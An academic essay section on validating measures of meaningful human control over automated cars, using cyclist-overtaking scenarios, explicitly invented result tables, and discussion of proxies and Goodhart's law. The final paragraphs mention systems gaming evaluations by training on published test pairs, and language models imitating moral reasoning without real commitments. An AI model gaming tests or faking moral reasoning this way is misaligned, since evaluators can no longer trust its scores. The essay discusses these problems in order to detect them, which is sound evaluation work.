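In the simulation, the policymaker cares about staying in the lane, the driver about time, and the cyclist about distance and not having a car behind for long. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or keep following. When all three people's reasons had equal weight, overtaking with the small gap scored highest and following scored lowest. Giving more weight to the cyclist favoured the large gap, and giving more to the policymaker favoured following. Suryana and colleagues say they do not endorse breaking traffic rules and that the results show tensions between people's reasons.

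The scoring functions help to explain the result for the small gap. Once the car is closer to the cyclist than a set threshold, the cyclist's score for distance falls gradually as the gap shrinks. Suryana set this threshold at 8 metres in a related simulation in his dissertation. With that value, a car 1.5 metres away scores 0.27 for distance and a car 0.8 metres away scores 0.24. The car is beside the cyclist for only a few seconds, so averaging over the whole trip makes the difference even smaller, and breaking a law that requires a 1.5-metre gap barely changes the score.

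That related simulation used such scores to decide when the car should plan a new path. Without the scores, the car followed the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. When the car used them, the driver's score for time fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car then planned a path through the opposite lane, which it had previously treated much like an obstacle. It arrived in 18 seconds.

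A high score alone does not establish tracking, because a car may take a good path for an irrelevant reason, such as a worn lane marking. But scoring can complement scenario pairs. The evaluator could fix the weights and functions in advance, use the scores to work out which path each scene requires, and then check whether the car's choice changes accordingly.

### Testing each person in the chain

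To test tracing, the evaluator examines people, who for the car might include the driver, the engineer who set the passing distance and the manager who approved the car's release. The evaluator specifies a type of failure, such as leaving cyclists too little room in low sun, and gives each person three tests.

To test technical understanding, the evaluator shows the person 20 new scenes, asks them to predict what the car will do in each, and then runs the scenes. The car should fail in half of them, so that someone who always predicts success gets only 10 right. A person who guesses at random would get 16 or more right only about 6 times in 1,000.

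*Moral understanding.* The person discusses several crashes, including one where the driver had half a second to react and one where an engineer already knew about the fault. Two assessors independently judge whether the person can explain who was at risk, who could fairly be blamed and why. People know which answers sound responsible, so the evaluator should also check records, such as what the manager did about last year's complaints from cyclists.

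To test authority, the evaluator has the person try to change the passing distance or withdraw the car from use, and records whether this works and how long it takes. The result is stronger evidence of authority than a job description. The test matters because the stricter reading of tracing requires the ability to prevent bad outcomes, and because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want responsibility to match a person's ability and authority.

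The results might look like this (again invented):

| Person | Correct predictions | Moral understanding | Authority over passing distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 11 of 20 | Adequate | None |
| Engineer | 18 of 20 | Inadequate, blames the driver for every crash | Needs the manager's approval |
| Manager | 10 of 20 | Adequate | Can change it within a day |

At least one person does well on each test, but nobody does well on all three, so none of these people meets the tracing condition. The company could teach the manager how the car fails and then repeat the tests with new scenes.

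Baum and colleagues propose a standard of responsibility that requires less understanding. They argue that a person who delegates work to an AI agent is answerable for what it does, even without being at fault, if that person could have taken precautions earlier. By analogy, the manager might have to answer for a crash even after making only 10 correct predictions. The tracing condition would still fail, because the manager does not understand the car well enough.

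### Changing the car but not the display

Once evaluators can measure tracking directly, they can test whether an operator score also measures it. The most informative experiment varies how well the car responds to reasons while keeping its displays, sounds and steering feel the same. If the score measures tracking, it should change when the car's responsiveness to reasons changes.

Suppose the evaluator randomly assigns 200 drivers to four groups of 50. Half of the drivers supervise a car that responds to cyclists, and half supervise a car that ignores them. Within each half, 50 drivers get a plain display and 50 get a polished one. All receive the same instructions. The averages below are invented and show trust ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

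| | Plain display | Polished display |
|---|---|---|
| The car responds to cyclists | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| The car ignores cyclists | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The polished display raised trust by 0.8 points, but responding to cyclists raised it by only 0.1. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the confidence interval for the effect of responding to cyclists runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, so a large effect is unlikely. These results would be strong evidence against using the trust rating to measure tracking.

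Before drawing that conclusion, the evaluator has to run the scenario pairs with the drivers present. Attentive drivers might correct the worse car so well that the two human-machine systems track the cyclist's safety equally. There would then be no difference in tracking for the trust ratings to reflect.

If trust had fallen to 3.5 with the car that ignores cyclists, the evaluator would also want to know why, because drivers may lose trust only after failures they notice. Including some failures out of their sight would show whether the rating measures tracking or just the failures drivers saw.

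George and colleagues' comparison of two steering modes resembles the display half of this experiment. The match is imperfect because the steering mode also affected how easily drivers could intervene, so their actual control may have differed between modes.

To test tracing, the evaluator would keep the car the same and change what the drivers know, for example by teaching half of them when the car fails to detect cyclists. If those drivers' correct predictions rise from 11 to 17 out of 20 but their awareness score stays at 80 per cent, the awareness questions do not measure the technical understanding that tracing requires.

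### Correlations for and against a proxy

An experiment with two versions of one car does not establish whether a score can rank many different systems. To find out, the evaluator could test 60 versions of driving software, each with its own group of drivers, and arrange the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod table, as Campbell and Fiske recommend. The table needs at least two concepts and two methods. Here the concepts are tracking and comfort, and the methods are questionnaires and recordings of the car. The evaluator claims that the trust questionnaire measures tracking. Both sets of correlations are invented.

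| Scores compared | What they are supposed to share | Supports the proxy | Refutes the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating and scenario-pair score | Concept | .65 | .10 |
| Comfort rating and recorded smoothness | Concept | .60 | .60 |
| Trust rating and comfort rating | Method | .25 | .75 |
| Scenario-pair score and recorded smoothness | Method | .15 | .15 |
| Trust rating and recorded smoothness | Neither | .15 | .45 |
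| Comfort rating and scenario-pair score | Neither | .10 | .05 |

In the supporting results, trust correlates much more strongly with the scenario-pair score than with either measure of comfort. In the refuting results, it barely correlates with the scenario-pair score but correlates strongly with comfort, even when comfort is measured from a recording rather than a questionnaire. The trust questionnaire would then mostly reflect how pleasant the ride was. With 60 versions, an observed correlation of .10 is compatible with a true correlation of up to about .35, which would still be too weak for trust to replace the direct test.

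The experiment would still be needed even if the correlations supported the measure. Expensive software might respond better to cyclists and also come with a better display. Trust would then correlate with tracking only because of the display, and a manufacturer could raise its trust ratings by copying the display without improving tracking.

The scenario-pair score needs validation too. It should fall when engineers switch off the car's detection of cyclists. Two teams that independently build scenario pairs from the same list of reasons should also rank the 60 versions similarly. If their rankings differ greatly, the score depends too much on who chose the scenes.

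### The dispute over a moral criterion

All of these tests depend on someone deciding which reasons matter. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) states that tracking "is not value neutral". In *CARE-Drive*, overtaking became less likely when the passenger was in a hurry, and the researchers treated this as unexpected because time pressure makes human drivers more assertive. A legislator could call the same result correct, since being in a hurry is no reason to cross a double solid line. The main objection to direct testing is therefore that it presents one group's moral opinion as a numerical measurement.

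The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron considered a similar problem with well-being questionnaires in "Is Construct Validation Valid?" (2016). They argued that researchers relied on correlations between scores and avoided the question of what well-being is, and that good validation needs more theory about the value being measured. If the same is true of control, evaluators cannot avoid the moral question by using operator measures. An evaluator who presents good awareness scores as evidence of control has already assumed that the questions covered the facts that mattered.

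Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach made a related argument about algorithms in "Measurement and Fairness" (2021). They recommended separating the concept of fairness, which people disagree about, from any particular way of measuring it, so that others can dispute each. For the car, the evaluator would publish the list of reasons as well as the results. Only the decision to count the legal distance as a relevant reason is a moral judgement. The finding that the car leaves cyclists 80 centimetres is factual, and so is the conditional claim that the car fails if that reason counts.

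This reply does not remove the disagreement, but the evaluator can check how much the verdict depends on it by repeating the analysis with several defensible lists of reasons. A car that ignores cyclists fails whether the list contains the law, the cyclist's safety or the driver's wish to avoid hurting anyone, but a car that rolls through an empty junction fails if the list contains the law and may pass if it contains only the driver's reasons. A report should make clear that the first verdict is much more secure.

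Baum and colleagues suggest another way to settle whose reasons count, by looking at people's roles. The head of the research group has reasons to protect her students' time because she is their supervisor, even if those reasons rest on principles that apply to everyone. Tying reasons to roles also answers Veluwenkamp's worry that reasons shared by everyone cannot identify who is in control. Baum and colleagues accept that reasonable people in the same role may specify its reasons differently, so they want the specification to be open to challenge and revision. Their answer works best when one person delegates a task to a machine. A cyclist on a public road has not delegated anything to the car, and her claim to 1.5 metres of clearance comes from the law and the danger she is in.

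Critics have also attacked the concept of meaningful human control itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge complaints that it is ill-defined and ignores the context in which people use a system. Scott Robbins drew attention to its "many meanings". Jovana Davidovic argued that human control can serve different purposes, which call for different kinds of control. If they are right, evidence that a score measures tracking and tracing will not satisfy someone who wants control for the sake of human dignity, for example. This limits what a validation study can establish, but it is not an objection to measuring tracking and tracing, as long as the evaluator says what the measurement is for.

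### When a proxy becomes a target

Even a well-validated proxy can lose its value once people have an incentive to improve their scores on it, a principle known as Goodhart's law. For example, a trust score might predict tracking well until regulators begin to approve cars based on it. Manufacturers could then raise the score by giving the car a friendlier voice, and the correlation found in the earlier study would no longer hold.

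Intervention measures are especially easy to satisfy without careful review. Suppose a company requires its reviewers to override at least 5 per cent of a hiring program's decisions, to prove that they are paying attention. In a batch of 300 decisions with 30 errors, a reviewer can meet the requirement by overriding 15 at random. On average, this corrects 1.5 errors and overturns 13.5 sound decisions.

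Measures closer to tracking have the same weakness. Suryana describes an arrangement in which the car's planner chooses the path with the highest score for human reasons. A high score then shows that the planner works as designed, and is no longer independent evidence that the car responds to those reasons. Any fault in the scoring formula also becomes a fault in the driving. Since the formula gives nearly the same score to a gap of 80 centimetres as to one of 1.5 metres, a planner that maximises the score will pass closer to the cyclist for small gains elsewhere.

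Engineers could also train a car on the published scenario pairs. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a similar "facsimile problem" in language models, where a model imitates the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. The evaluator can check for training on the published pairs by keeping some pairs secret and building new ones for each test. If a car makes the right change in 39 of 40 published pairs but in only 24 of 40 new ones of the same kinds, it was probably trained on the published pairs. After a regulator adopts an operator score, the evaluator should again compare operator scores with results on new pairs, because an earlier validation study cannot show how well the score works once manufacturers are trying to raise it.
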